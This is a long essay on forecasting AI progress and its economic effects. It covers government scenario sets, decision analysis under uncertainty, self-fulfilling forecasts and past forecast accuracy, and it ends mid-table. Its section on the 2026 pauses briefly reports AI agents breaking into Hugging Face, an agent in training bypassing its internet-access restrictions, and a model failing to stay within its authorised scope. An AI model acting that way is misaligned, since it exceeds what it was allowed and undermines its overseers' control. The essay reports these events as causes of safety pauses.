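They assigned no probabilities because they considered AI's future too uncertain. But they did ask the experts for their expectations, which matched the two middle scenarios. Every expert thought a wide range of outcomes plausible, and for some that range included AI that surpasses people at nearly everything by 2030. A planner could reasonably conclude that the middle scenarios are more likely than the outer two, but not how much more likely.

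### The UK's five scenarios

The Government Office for Science, which advises UK ministers, also covers AI's effects on society in *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026). It built its first set of scenarios in 2023 with the help of more than 70 experts. They chose five factors that were both important and very uncertain and described two extreme outcomes for each, which gave 32 combinations. They removed the implausible ones, leaving 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative.

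For the 2026 edition, the office made job displacement a sixth factor, separate from adoption, and rewrote all the scenarios. It also added a scenario, Augmented Growth, to better balance risks and opportunities. Each factor has a score from 1 to 5.

| Scenario | Capability | Spread of access | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
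| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

A high score for security means that AI does what its operators intend and that misuse does less damage. A high score for job displacement means that AI mostly replaces workers instead of helping them.

The Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy scenarios assume equally capable AI, which can do most of what a remote worker could. In Augmented Growth, people stay involved in most tasks, unemployment is stable and growth returns to the rates of the early 2000s. In Transformation Economy, firms automate whole roles and only half of the people they replace find new jobs. Consumers then spend less, which cancels almost all the growth that AI would have brought. Even if the Treasury knew how likely AI was to reach this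 level of capability, it wouldn't know which of these economies to expect.

The Government Office for Science puts estimates of likelihood outside the scope of its work. It regards AI as a case of deep uncertainty, in which people don't know even the range of possible outcomes, and it doesn't think more data or calculation would resolve this. The Centre for Future Generations chose its scenarios to provoke thought as well as to be plausible.

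One can't simply add probabilities to the UK or OECD scenarios. The UK scenarios overlap, since the real future could combine parts of several or move from one to another, and the OECD scenarios don't cover every plausible path. Karger and colleagues avoided both problems by asking which scenario would best match the real future.

Probabilities from one set of scenarios can't be applied to another, because the sets define slow progress differently. The economists gave a 39% chance to slow progress in which AI can do about half of day-long freelance software jobs. In the UK's slowest scenarios, AI writes nearly all code and outperforms experts at software engineering.

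### Hidden judgements about likelihood

Authors who leave out probabilities still judge likelihood when they decide which scenarios are plausible enough to include. The OECD's range starts with a scenario in which AI stalls at about its late-2025 level. In the UK's slowest scenarios, AI is still substantially more capable in 2030 than it was in mid-2026. Timing explains part of this difference, since METR's newer results suggest that AI has already passed the level in the OECD's first scenario. But progress could still stall at a higher level, and the UK set has no scenario for that.

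The UK's general findings also contain forecasts. The Government Office for Science expects a few companies to keep dominating the most advanced AI, but in its Open Frontier scenario many companies and countries compete at that level. This implies that the office considers that part of the scenario less likely.

Departments make further judgements when they choose which scenarios to use. The UK's Department of Health and Social Care assumed that AI would be highly capable and tested its plans against only the three scenarios with more capable AI. That is a sensible way to find out how very capable AI would strain the health service, but it misses the problems that slow progress could cause. In Slow Burn, which the department left out, public opposition deters some uses of AI in healthcare, and many start-ups collapse in a market correction. A health service that had signed long contracts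 with those start-ups would be in trouble. If the department had stated how likely it thought slow progress was, outsiders could judge whether it was right to leave that scenario out.

### The climate debate

Climate researchers argued about the same question 25 years ago. In 2000, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, published 40 scenarios for greenhouse gas emissions without assigning them probabilities. Its next assessment, in 2001, used such scenarios to project warming of 1.4 to 5.8°C between 1990 and 2100. Stephen Schneider, a climate scientist at Stanford University, objected in the journal Nature that policymakers couldn't judge how serious the projected warming was without knowing how likely the high end was. He argued that if the experts wouldn't estimate this, users would supply their own probabilities, and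 most users knew less than the experts.

In July 2001, the climate scientists Tom Wigley and Sarah Raper treated the scenarios as equally likely and calculated a 90% chance of warming between 1.7 and 4.9°C. Equal weights make the result depend on how many scenarios of each kind happen to be in the set, so they are less neutral than they look. The same would happen with AI. Equal weights on the UK's five scenarios give the fastest trajectory a 20% chance, while equal weights on the three levels of capability those scenarios share give it 33%. Equal weights on the OECD's four scenarios give the fastest trajectory 25%.

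Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakićenović, who had helped write the emissions scenarios, replied to Schneider that the probabilities used in natural science don't suit social questions. Natural scientists can estimate a probability by repeating an experiment and counting the results, but no one can do this for countries' energy choices over the twenty-first century. Emissions depend on choices people have yet to make, and each scenario describes what would follow from a particular set of them. Grübler and Nakićenović feared that probabilities would replace real uncertainty with spurious expert opinion.

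Their reply is most convincing when the reader is making the choice. A government considering a carbon tax needs to know what the tax would do, not how likely the government is to introduce it. But people regularly forecast other people's choices, for example before elections. The UK's AI scenarios already assume no intervention by the UK government. Much of what they leave open, such as how fast American companies improve their models, is beyond a British minister's control. Probabilities for those developments would be useful to the minister, even though they would be judgements rather than measured frequencies.

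A later dispute gave both sides new evidence. Around 2011, climate researchers adopted four standard pathways, again without probabilities. In the highest, RCP8.5, human influence adds 8.5 watts of heating per square metre of the Earth's surface by 2100. Many studies treated RCP8.5 as "business as usual", the future to expect without new climate policies. In a 2020 article in Nature, Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters called this misleading, partly because RCP8.5 assumes that coal use will grow about fivefold by 2100. Later that year, Christopher Schwalm and colleagues defended the pathway because total carbon dioxide emissions since 2005 had followed it closely, and they thought it useful for assessing risks up to 2050. In 2021, the IPCC judged that emissions as high as those in RCP8.5 had a low likelihood.

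As Schneider had predicted, users supplied their own probability, which was likely too high. But a probability published in 2011 could also have become misleading, because the price of solar power then fell much faster than most forecasters expected. An unlikely scenario can still be useful, for example to test how much warming a sea wall or a crop could withstand. Researchers made the mistake of using one scenario as both a stress test and a forecast. A dated estimate of its likelihood would have made that mistake easier to notice.

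### Plans that work in many futures

Sarma and colleagues advise planners to spend less time debating exact probabilities and more time on scenarios that are plausible, serious and demanding. They compare AGI to a conflict over Taiwan, which defence planners prepare for without first agreeing how likely it is.

Robust decision making, a method developed by RAND researchers including Robert Lempert, takes this approach further. It starts from a proposed plan instead of a forecast. Analysts simulate the plan in hundreds or thousands of possible futures and look for the conditions in which it fails. They then revise the plan, test it again, and show decision-makers what each version costs and protects against. The UK's stress tests have a similar aim but use discussion of five futures instead of simulation. The earlier edition, the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*,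 describes that aim as finding a resilient course of action.

Suppose a government is considering three schemes to help workers who lose their jobs to AI. In this invented example, each figure is a scheme's cost plus the harm the scheme fails to prevent.

| Option | Slow progress | Moderate progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 3 | 20 |
| Small scheme that can expand | 1 | 2 | 8 |
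| Large scheme now | 6 | 5 | 5 |

Regret is the difference between an option's result and the best available result in the same future. The greatest regret is 15 for doing nothing, 6 for the large scheme and 3 for the small one. A government that wanted to keep its greatest regret as small as possible would choose the small scheme, without using probabilities.

Here, probabilities lead to the same choice. With the surveyed economists' average probabilities, the expected loss is 4.2 for doing nothing, 2.5 for the small scheme and 5.4 for the large one. If the chances of slow and moderate progress keep the same ratio to each other, the small scheme remains best until the chance of rapid progress passes about 57%. Two officials who put that chance at 5% and 50% would therefore both choose the small scheme.

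But the result depends on which futures the analysts include. Suppose they add one in which AI advances far beyond the rapid scenario and the losses are 100, 60 and 20. The small scheme's greatest regret rises to 40 while the large scheme's stays at 6, so the large scheme becomes the preferred choice, however unlikely the new future is.

Sarma and colleagues see a similar danger in the argument that preparing too little for AGI would be worse than preparing too much. Taken to extremes, it can justify almost any spending, because there is always some catastrophe that the money might prevent. Money spent this way is unavailable for present problems, and hasty regulation can favour large companies over start-ups. Analysts can limit this danger by working out how likely the worst futures would have to be for the more expensive plan to be worth it.

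### When the probability changes the decision

Suppose a measure costs 1 and averts a loss of 20 if AI progress is rapid, but does nothing otherwise. It pays on average if the chance of rapid progress is above 1/20, or 5%. The middle half of the surveyed economists put that chance between 6.7% and 20%, so they would all accept the measure. If the measure averted a loss of only 8, the threshold would be 1/8, or 12.5%, and some of them would accept it while others would reject it.

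| Loss averted under rapid progress | Threshold | Average gain at a 6.7% chance | Average gain at a 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5% | 0.34 | 3.0 |
| 8 | 12.5% | −0.46 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 25% | −0.73 | −0.2 |

These economists' disagreement about rapid progress changes the decision only if the measure averts losses of between 5 and 15 times its cost. They would all accept a measure that averts more than that and refuse one that averts less. There is less agreement within the other groups. A quarter of the AI experts and a quarter of the superforecasters gave rapid progress a chance of about 5% or less, so for them even the first measure would at best break even.

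The loss averted is itself a forecast, and economists disagree more about the effects of rapid progress than about its probability. Two economists who both gave rapid progress a 14% chance would still disagree about the measure if one thought it averted a loss of 4 and the other a loss of 20.

Benefits in other scenarios lower the threshold. If the measure that averts 8 also brings a benefit of 0.5 whatever happens, what it averts under rapid progress only has to justify the other half of the cost. The threshold falls from 12.5% to 6.25%, and the middle half of economists agree again. Sarma and colleagues recommend investments that could bring such benefits, including technical experts in government, the ability to test AI systems, and forums for international coordination. They expect these to be worthwhile whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050.

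The thresholds also apply only if a government cares just about average gains and losses. It might pay more than the average loss to avoid a disaster it couldn't recover from, as people do when they insure their houses. That would lower the threshold for measures against the worst outcomes.

### Deciding when to reconsider

A government may be able to wait for clear signs of rapid progress before acting. Suppose it would spend the 1 only if those signs appeared, and would still avert 6 of the loss of 8. If p is the chance of rapid progress, waiting is worth 5p on average and acting now is worth 8p − 1. Waiting is better if p is below one in three, so economists who disagree about acting now could still agree to wait. But if late action averted only 1, waiting would gain nothing.

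Sarma and colleagues propose choosing in advance which developments should make planners reconsider. Their two examples are AI completing several-week software projects on its own and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. They think either development would call for a review of plans that assume AGI is a long way off.

Outsiders might struggle to tell when AI had passed either mark. Two working weeks, or 80 hours, is five times the longest time horizon that METR can measure reliably. If time horizons doubled every four months, AI would go from that limit to 80 hours in about nine months, perhaps before anyone had a good enough test. AI companies have the best data on automated research, but they may not want to share it with competitors and regulators.

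Different policies should also respond to different signs. Sarma and colleagues want security measures to take effect as soon as a model exists that can help someone design a dangerous pathogen, before it goes on sale. Governments can adjust retraining and unemployment support as jobs and wages change, but they need years to set up the programmes. The RAND team would keep funding for AI research and infrastructure steady, because stopping and starting with each new forecast is expensive.

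Signs of job losses appear in some employment data but not in others. *'We are driving in the fog'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that a dashboard from the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the payroll company ADP shows employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in jobs exposed to AI falling by more than 4% a year. The overall job market still looks calm, so a trigger based on national unemployment would miss this decline. A trigger based on exposed jobs would depend on which measure of exposure it used. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, compared five such measures and found that they disagree most about the jobs people worry about most, such as telemarketing and tax preparation.

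Even a clear fall in employment may have a cause other than AI. Karger and colleagues cite a Danish study that found a similar decline among young workers but no strong link between the decline and firms' adoption of generative AI.

Sarma and colleagues also warn against "trip wires" that set off a fixed response. AI has already passed professional exams and mastered tests that their designers expected to last for years, but no single milestone changed policy dramatically. They think thresholds are hard to set in advance and that people will dispute what crossing one means. The same history could be a reason to commit in advance, because a government that promises only to reconsider can keep delaying. An automatic response makes most sense when the sign is easy to measure and the response is easy to reverse. For example, the US automatically extends unemployment benefits when a state's unemployment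 rate passes set levels.

### Policies for mild and severe scenarios

Karger and colleagues cite policy frameworks from Korinek and from Anthropic that grade proposals by how severe AI's effects turn out to be. The proposals range from training grants to sovereign wealth funds (state-owned investment funds) and new taxes. In its 2025 list, Anthropic treats training grants as useful in nearly any scenario, help for displaced workers as a response to moderate disruption, and a national fund with stakes in AI as a response to the fastest change.

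Help for displaced workers might be worthwhile even if AI progress is slow. Karger and colleagues cite research on Trade Adjustment Assistance, a US programme for workers who lose their jobs to foreign competition. The research found that the programme shortened unemployment by nearly four months on average, raised workers' total earnings by more than $18,000, and paid for itself once its wider effects on public finances were counted. If a similar programme for workers displaced by AI did as well, it would be worth having whatever the probability of rapid progress. But it could do much worse under rapid progress, because AI might also take over the jobs people had retrained for.

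A national AI fund is harder to justify without a probability, because much of its benefit would come from scenarios in which AI companies earn an enormous share of income. But waiting for those profits to appear could leave too little time to pass a law. A government could start with inexpensive preparation by drafting the law and deciding which assets the fund would hold. In the earlier example of waiting, late action gained 5 under rapid progress. If preparation costing 0.1 made that possible, it would be worthwhile whenever the chance of rapid progress was above 2%. Economists who disagreed about creating the fund could therefore still agree to prepare for it.

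Karger and colleagues asked respondents whether they supported each of six policies and how each would affect GDP and labour force participation, both overall and under rapid AI progress. Among economists, 71.8% supported retraining for AI, 37.4% supported a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone), and 13.7% supported a government job guarantee. The general public supported targeted measures like retraining, but also the broader universal basic income and job guarantee.

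Beliefs about AI progress probably explain little of this difference. On average, the public put the chance of rapid progress at 18% and the economists put it at 14%. That gap changes whether a policy is worth adopting only if the policy would avert losses of between about 5.5 and 7 times its cost. The public also expected a smaller fall in labour force participation under rapid progress than the economists did. The two groups are more likely to disagree about how well the policies would work or what a government should provide.

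Asking separately about a policy's effect under rapid progress can help identify why someone opposes it. An economist may oppose a job guarantee because they think rapid progress is unlikely, because they think the guarantee would work badly even then, or because they object to it in principle. If AI progress did become rapid, only an economist with the first reason would have to change their mind.

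In July 2026, economists with very different expectations of AI signed a joint statement, "We Must Act Now". Lichtenberg counts more than 200 signatories, including 16 Nobel laureates and the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic. They warned that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years, which could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time. They called on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study these changes and build institutions that steer AI towards complementing people.

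The statement uses "may" and "could" and gives no probabilities, which probably made it easier for the signatories to agree. Acemoglu, who published one of the lowest estimates of AI's effect on productivity, signed it, and Korinek, whose model reaches 18% growth, helped to organise it. Acemoglu has become more worried about disruption in the near term and wants to redirect AI to benefit workers, but his signature doesn't mean that he now expects explosive growth. Research into AI's economic effects also costs little compared with the changes the statement describes, so even someone who thinks those changes unlikely can support it.

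The three points do not include a specific tax, benefit or budget. If a government proposed a measure worth adopting only if the chance of rapid progress was above 12.5%, the signatories might well disagree about it, as the surveyed economists would. They would then have to say how likely they think rapid progress is and how much harm the measure would prevent.

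## What happens when people believe a forecast and act on it?

A detailed story about the future can seem more likely than a vague one, although adding details can't make it more likely. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested this in July 1982 on 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. They asked some how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked others how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would completely suspend relations that year. The second scenario includes the first, so it can't be more likely. Yet the average estimate was 0.47% with the invasion and 0.14% without it.

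In results published in 1983, Tversky and Kahneman found a smaller effect for oil. The forecasters gave a 0.22% chance to a 30% fall in American oil consumption, but a 0.36% chance to the same fall combined with a dramatic price rise.

No forecaster saw both versions, so none contradicted themselves. *Conjunction Fallacy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that this also rules out the common excuse that people read the short version as "a suspension without an invasion", because those who saw only that version had no reason to read it that way. The longer version may have reminded some people of a route to the outcome they would have missed. If so, the estimate for the short version was too low, but the two averages still can't both be right.

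Tversky and Kahneman think people start by asking an easier question: how likely would the outcome be if the cause occurred? A break in relations would be quite likely after an invasion, and this raises people's estimate of the chance that both will happen. In another of their experiments, 58% of students thought a randomly chosen man was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. Only 29% made this mistake when the question was about one man's heart attack and an unrelated man's age.

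The wording of the question also affects how many people make the heart attack mistake. When the researchers asked for percentages, 65% of students made it, but only 25% did when asked how many of 100 men fitted each description. According to Collins in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argues that such wording makes many biases disappear. Here it removed more than half of the errors, but not all of them.

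This bias may lead people to overestimate the probability of an outcome when they hear the steps toward it as a story, particularly if each step seems to cause the next. Yudkowsky describes the opposite bias, in which people who split an outcome into many steps underestimate its probability.

### A crisis set in 2028

On Sunday 22 February 2026, the investment research firm Citrini Research published an essay about a hypothetical economic crisis caused by AI. The firm wrote it with the investor Alap Shah as a memo from June 2028. In the scenario, companies replace office workers with AI, the workers spend less, and the pressure on profits leads companies to buy more AI. US unemployment reaches 10.2%, and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies' shares, falls by 38% (Fortune, 2026).

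The story contains many details linked by cause and effect, like those that misled the forecasters in Istanbul. Citrini (2026) invents news headlines about real companies. In September 2027, for example, the software firm Zendesk breaks the terms of a $5 billion loan because AI has taken over customer service. Life insurers hold similar loans, and house prices in San Francisco have fallen 11% in a year by June 2028.

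The preface to Citrini Research's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* calls it "a scenario, not a prediction" and offers it as preparation for "left tail risks", meaning unlikely bad outcomes. The preface gives no probability for the scenario. In an earlier commentary on the American economy, the firm had described growth as robust and argued that weakness in the job market was easing.

US shares fell the next day. The S&P 500 lost 1%, and a fund that holds software companies lost 4.8%, according to Bloomberg figures in Mint's *Markets slide after viral AI paper predicts job losses, recession*. IBM had its worst day in 25 years. Kanchwala (2026), in *AI Set To Devastate White-Collar Jobs & Spark Economic Spiral*, states that the essay directly contributed to the fall, but doesn't test the claim. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) says only that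 the fall "may have been" the first market dip partly caused by a self-published work of fiction.

The pattern of losses offers some evidence that the essay contributed to the fall. The delivery company DoorDash and the investment firms Blackstone and KKR all appear in the essay, and their shares fell heavily. But investors who were already worried about AI might have sold the same shares without reading it. The software fund ended the day about 35% below its September peak, so it must already have been about 32% below that peak before that Monday. FXStreet's *The Citrini report* attributes the fall mainly to crowded positions, with so many investors betting on AI that even a hypothetical risk gave them a reason to take profits. The essay also appeared while the stock market was closed, so researchers can't compare prices just before and just after publication.

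Even if the essay did move prices, investors needn't have thought a crisis likely. If shares would be worth 38% less in the crisis than otherwise, investors who raised their estimate of its probability by 2.6 percentage points would value shares 1% lower on average. A reader who had never considered this path might reasonably raise their estimate that much, or might do so only because the story was vivid.

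In *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, the economist Paul Krugman compares the episode to Orson Welles's 1938 radio play about a Martian invasion. He writes that thousands of listeners panicked even though the programme occasionally reminded them that it was a drama. A label such as "not a prediction" may likewise do little once a story is spreading. But corrections can spread too. Within days, Frank Flight of the trading firm Citadel Securities had published a rebuttal based on current economic data.

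### How belief can change the path

A forecast is self-fulfilling if people's response makes it come true, and self-defeating if their response keeps it from coming true. Shah seems to hope that his scenario will be self-defeating. After the market fall, he called on governments to consider taxing windfall gains from AI to soften job losses, according to Bloomberg's *Citrini Report Author Maps Out Playbook for Dealing With AI* (2026).

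Forecasts of fast AI progress can help bring it about. Sarma and colleagues note that optimistic forecasts attract money and talent, while pessimistic ones may reduce investment or make people complacent. Their example is Moore's Law, which began as an observation about how quickly computer chips were improving. The semiconductor industry then planned around it, and Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every firm knew it would fall behind if its chips improved more slowly than the law predicted.

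Rivalry can have the same effect in AI. A company that expects a competitor to build AGI soon has reason to spend more and hesitate to pause. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Its new policy is not to pause unless it has a significant lead over competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

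In an invented example, AGI requires a thousand times today's effective compute. If companies expect AGI within five and a half years, they invest enough for effective compute to grow fourfold a year. If they expect AGI later, they invest less, and effective compute grows threefold a year. A forecast of 5.0 years would then come true if companies believed it, and so would a forecast of 6.3 years. The technical facts are the same in both cases, so a forecaster can't use them to determine which date is right.

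Investors who believe AGI will come soon can pay for more chips and salaries, but if AGI depends on an idea that nobody has had, doubling the budget may not bring it any closer. Forecasts of early AGI can also alarm people. The same forecast may lead an investor to fund a data centre and a legislator to restrict it, and nobody has measured which response is stronger.

### Forecasts that stay correct after publication

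The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani argued in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954) that a published forecast can be correct even if people react to it. They looked for a forecast that already allows for that reaction.

Suppose a forecaster announces the chance, p, of a serious AI accident within five years. Companies and governments spend more on prevention when p is higher. If everyone believes the forecaster, the true chance becomes 0.6 − 0.5p.

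| Announced chance | True chance after people respond |
|---|---|
| 0% | 60% |
| 20% | 50% |
| 40% | 40% |
| 60% | 30% |
| 80% | 20% |

The forecast is correct only if the announced chance equals the true one:

p = 0.6 − 0.5p, so 1.5p = 0.6 and p = 0.4

Mathematicians call a forecast that remains correct after people react to it a fixed point. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) restates the general argument that one exists if the reaction is continuous and stays within limits. A probability meets the second condition because it stays between 0 and 1. If the forecaster announces 0, the true chance can't be lower, and if the forecaster announces 1, it can't be higher. If the true chance changes continuously as the announcement rises from 0 to 1, the two must be equal at some point.

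But a correct forecast may exist even if no one can find it. Palacio-Vera points out that the forecaster has to know how people will react, including how much they will believe the forecast. If people in the accident example respond only half as strongly, the true chance becomes 0.6 − 0.25p and the correct forecast is 48% instead of 40%. A forecaster who gained credibility would therefore have to change the forecast even if nothing about AI had changed.

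The effect of a forecast can also be discontinuous, and then there may be no correct number to announce. Suppose a government will impose strict controls if the announced chance is 50% or more, and those controls would cut the true chance from 60% to 10%. Any announcement of 50% or more is then too high, because the true chance falls to 10%, and any lower announcement is too low, because the true chance stays at 60%. Policies that take effect at a fixed threshold could create this problem, whereas a response that grows gradually with the forecast would avoid it.

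Later work disagrees about how serious the problem is. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) argues that accurate prediction is always possible, no matter how predictions influence events. The answer depends partly on what counts as accurate. In the trip-wire example, a forecaster could choose at random, announcing just under 50% four times out of five and exactly 50% otherwise. Over many cases, accidents would happen half the time, as forecast, but each announcement would be wrong for its own case.

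Palacio-Vera's own model divides people into "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, and "hermits", who do the opposite. Depositors in a bank run are trackers, and drivers avoiding a traffic jam are hermits. With enough hermits, people correct their expectations after each mistake, and a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is. If everyone is a tracker and believes the forecaster, a public forecast can be correct even when no private one could be, because the announcement determines what people do. AI companies resemble trackers when they invest because their rivals do, which is why two different dates could come true in the AGI example.

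Paying forecasters for accuracy doesn't guarantee that they will report a fixed point. Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters earn the most on average by reporting honest probabilities, provided the forecast doesn't affect the event. If it does, they can also gain by making the event easier to predict, as a reader comments on the AI Alignment Forum post *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*. Under a standard rule that penalises the squared error, a forecaster in the accident example would do best by announcing 42.5%. That would lower the true chance to 38.75%, which is slightly further from 50% and so easier to predict. The distortion is small here, but its size depends on how strongly people react.

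The correct forecast may not be the most useful one. Announcing a 60% risk of an accident would lower the actual risk to 30%, while announcing the correct figure of 40% would lower it only to 40%. A forecaster who cares about safety might be tempted to exaggerate, but people who noticed would stop responding to later warnings. An honest alternative is to publish two numbers, such as a 60% chance if nobody acts and a 40% chance given the expected response.

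### The pauses of 2026

AI developers showed in 2026 that they can choose to slow down. In July, a group of AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Anthropic halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

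OpenAI went further in September, after an agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access. The company announced that it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says the company also dropped plans to release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

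Some industry leaders want a broader slowdown. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that development needs to be paced and promised to match Anthropic's commitment to evaluators, according to the news agency ANI. But Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI.

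A forecaster who extends a trend line therefore also assumes something about what companies and governments will choose. But the pauses are only weak evidence that forecasts change the trajectory, because the companies acted after failures they had seen themselves. Amodei's essay is closer to a response to a forecast, since he wrote that AI had begun to speed up its own development. It is still unclear whether agreement with the essay will slow anyone down.

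The effect of the pauses on AI progress is also unknown. If time horizons double every four months, a complete two-week stop would make the horizon on any later date about 8% shorter. METR's measurements are too imprecise to detect a difference that small. OpenAI's pause in August was only partial, and its researchers may have used the time and chips for other work.

During a longer pause, competitors that keep going may narrow the gap, in which case the leading company slows down more than the industry does. A pause might also prevent an accident that would have led governments to stop development for years, so it could make AI arrive sooner. OpenAI has promised to resume training only when it is confident that it has added enough safeguards. A forecaster would have to estimate how long that will take, which depends on the company's standards as well as the technology.

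### Conditional forecasts and the effects of policy

Many forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. Suppose a forecaster sees a 40% chance of AGI by 2032 if development continues unrestrained, and a 10% chance if companies or governments restrain it. If restraint has a 30% chance, the unconditional forecast is:

0.7 × 40% + 0.3 × 10% = 31%

If events like those of September 2026 raised the chance of restraint to 50%, the unconditional forecast would fall to 25%, even though the forecaster's view of the technology hadn't changed. A reader who saw only the two unconditional forecasts might wrongly conclude that AGI had proved harder to build.

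Sarma and colleagues at RAND want forecasters to ask more conditional questions, such as how timelines would differ under different investment or diplomatic scenarios. Officials who are told only that an event has a 20% chance learn little about whether an action would change that chance. But the answers to conditional questions can still mislead, because governments often adopt a policy for reasons that also affect the outcome.

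Suppose there is a 20% chance that advanced AI is hard to control and an 80% chance that it is fairly safe. Governments would be more likely to agree on a treaty limiting AI if it were hard to control, because they would have seen more accidents. Suppose also that the treaty would halve the risk of catastrophe in both cases.

| | AI is hard to control (20%) | AI is fairly safe (80%) |
|---|---|---|
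| Chance of a treaty | 50% | 5% |
| Risk of catastrophe without a treaty | 20% | 1% |
| Risk of catastrophe with a treaty | 10% | 0.5% |

A forecaster who knows all this would put the risk at 7.3% if governments sign a treaty and 3.2% if they don't. The treaty looks harmful because governments mostly sign one when AI is hard to control. If they signed regardless of how hard AI was to control, the risk would be 2.4%, compared with 4.8% if they never signed. The conditional forecasts are correct, but an official who took the difference between them to be the treaty's effect would oppose a policy that halves the risk.

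People could make the same mistake with the economists' forecasts of growth to 2029, which were 1.3 percentage points a year higher under rapid AI progress than under slow progress. A law slowing AI down wouldn't necessarily reduce growth by that much. The economists may have pictured slow progress as the result of technical disappointment, with investors losing money on data centres, and a law could slow AI without that disappointment. The law could also have harmful effects that the scenario leaves out.

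Forecasters can reduce the problem by holding constant what governments know when they decide. For example, they could ask what the risk would be with and without a treaty, given the evidence available on 1 January 2028. They can also imagine that the policy passes for an unrelated reason, such as a single legislator changing sides. Or they can ask directly about a policy's effects, as Karger and colleagues did.

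Officials need answers to direct questions like these, but the answers are hard to check. If governments sign a treaty, nobody sees what would have happened without it. Researchers can test a smaller policy, such as a retraining scheme, by offering it to a random half of the applicants and following both halves. They can't do this with a worldwide pause in AI development, so estimates of its effect will depend heavily on the forecaster's model of how companies and governments respond.

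## How have past forecasts fared?

Someone in 2022 might have predicted that AI wouldn't visibly change total US employment by 2026 because it would still be unable to solve hard mathematics problems. They would have been right about employment but wrong about the reason. Learning from such a forecast requires checking its assumptions about AI's abilities separately from its predictions about how AI would affect people's lives.

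### The tournament's first results

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 asked for short-range forecasts as well as estimates of extinction risk, and 38 of its 172 questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the probabilities each group of forecasters had assigned to results that AI later achieved.

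| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| A gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The Olympiad result alone doesn't prove the superforecasters wrong, because events with a 2.3% chance sometimes happen. All four results together are harder to attribute to bad luck. If they were independent, their joint probability would be about 1 in 32,000 on the superforecasters' figures and about 1 in 500 on the experts'. But better training of language models can raise all four scores at once, so each group may have made one mistake that affected all four forecasts.

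Forecasters in the same tournament expected too much of other technologies. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for climate technology.

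Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts greatly improved accuracy, but there is no sign that the median beat the trend rule.

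### Surveys since 2022

After ChatGPT had made AI's progress obvious, forecasters still underestimated how well AI would do on some tests. In late 2025, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel expected the best AI system to solve 14% of the hard problems in the programming test LiveCodeBench Pro in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the institute.

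The set contained only 15 problems, so beating the forecast by five years exaggerates how far AI moved. A reader of the institute's post points out that GPT-5.2 solved five of them, and that earlier models had solved three between them, with none solving more than one. The experts' forecast of 14% amounts to about two problems, so it was too low.

A different group's forecasts for 2025 were much closer to what happened. Epoch AI analysed the forecasts of 421 people, mostly recruited by the newsletter AI Digest. Half of them expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, so the group expected far faster AI progress than most forecasters did.

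| Measure | When they forecast | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
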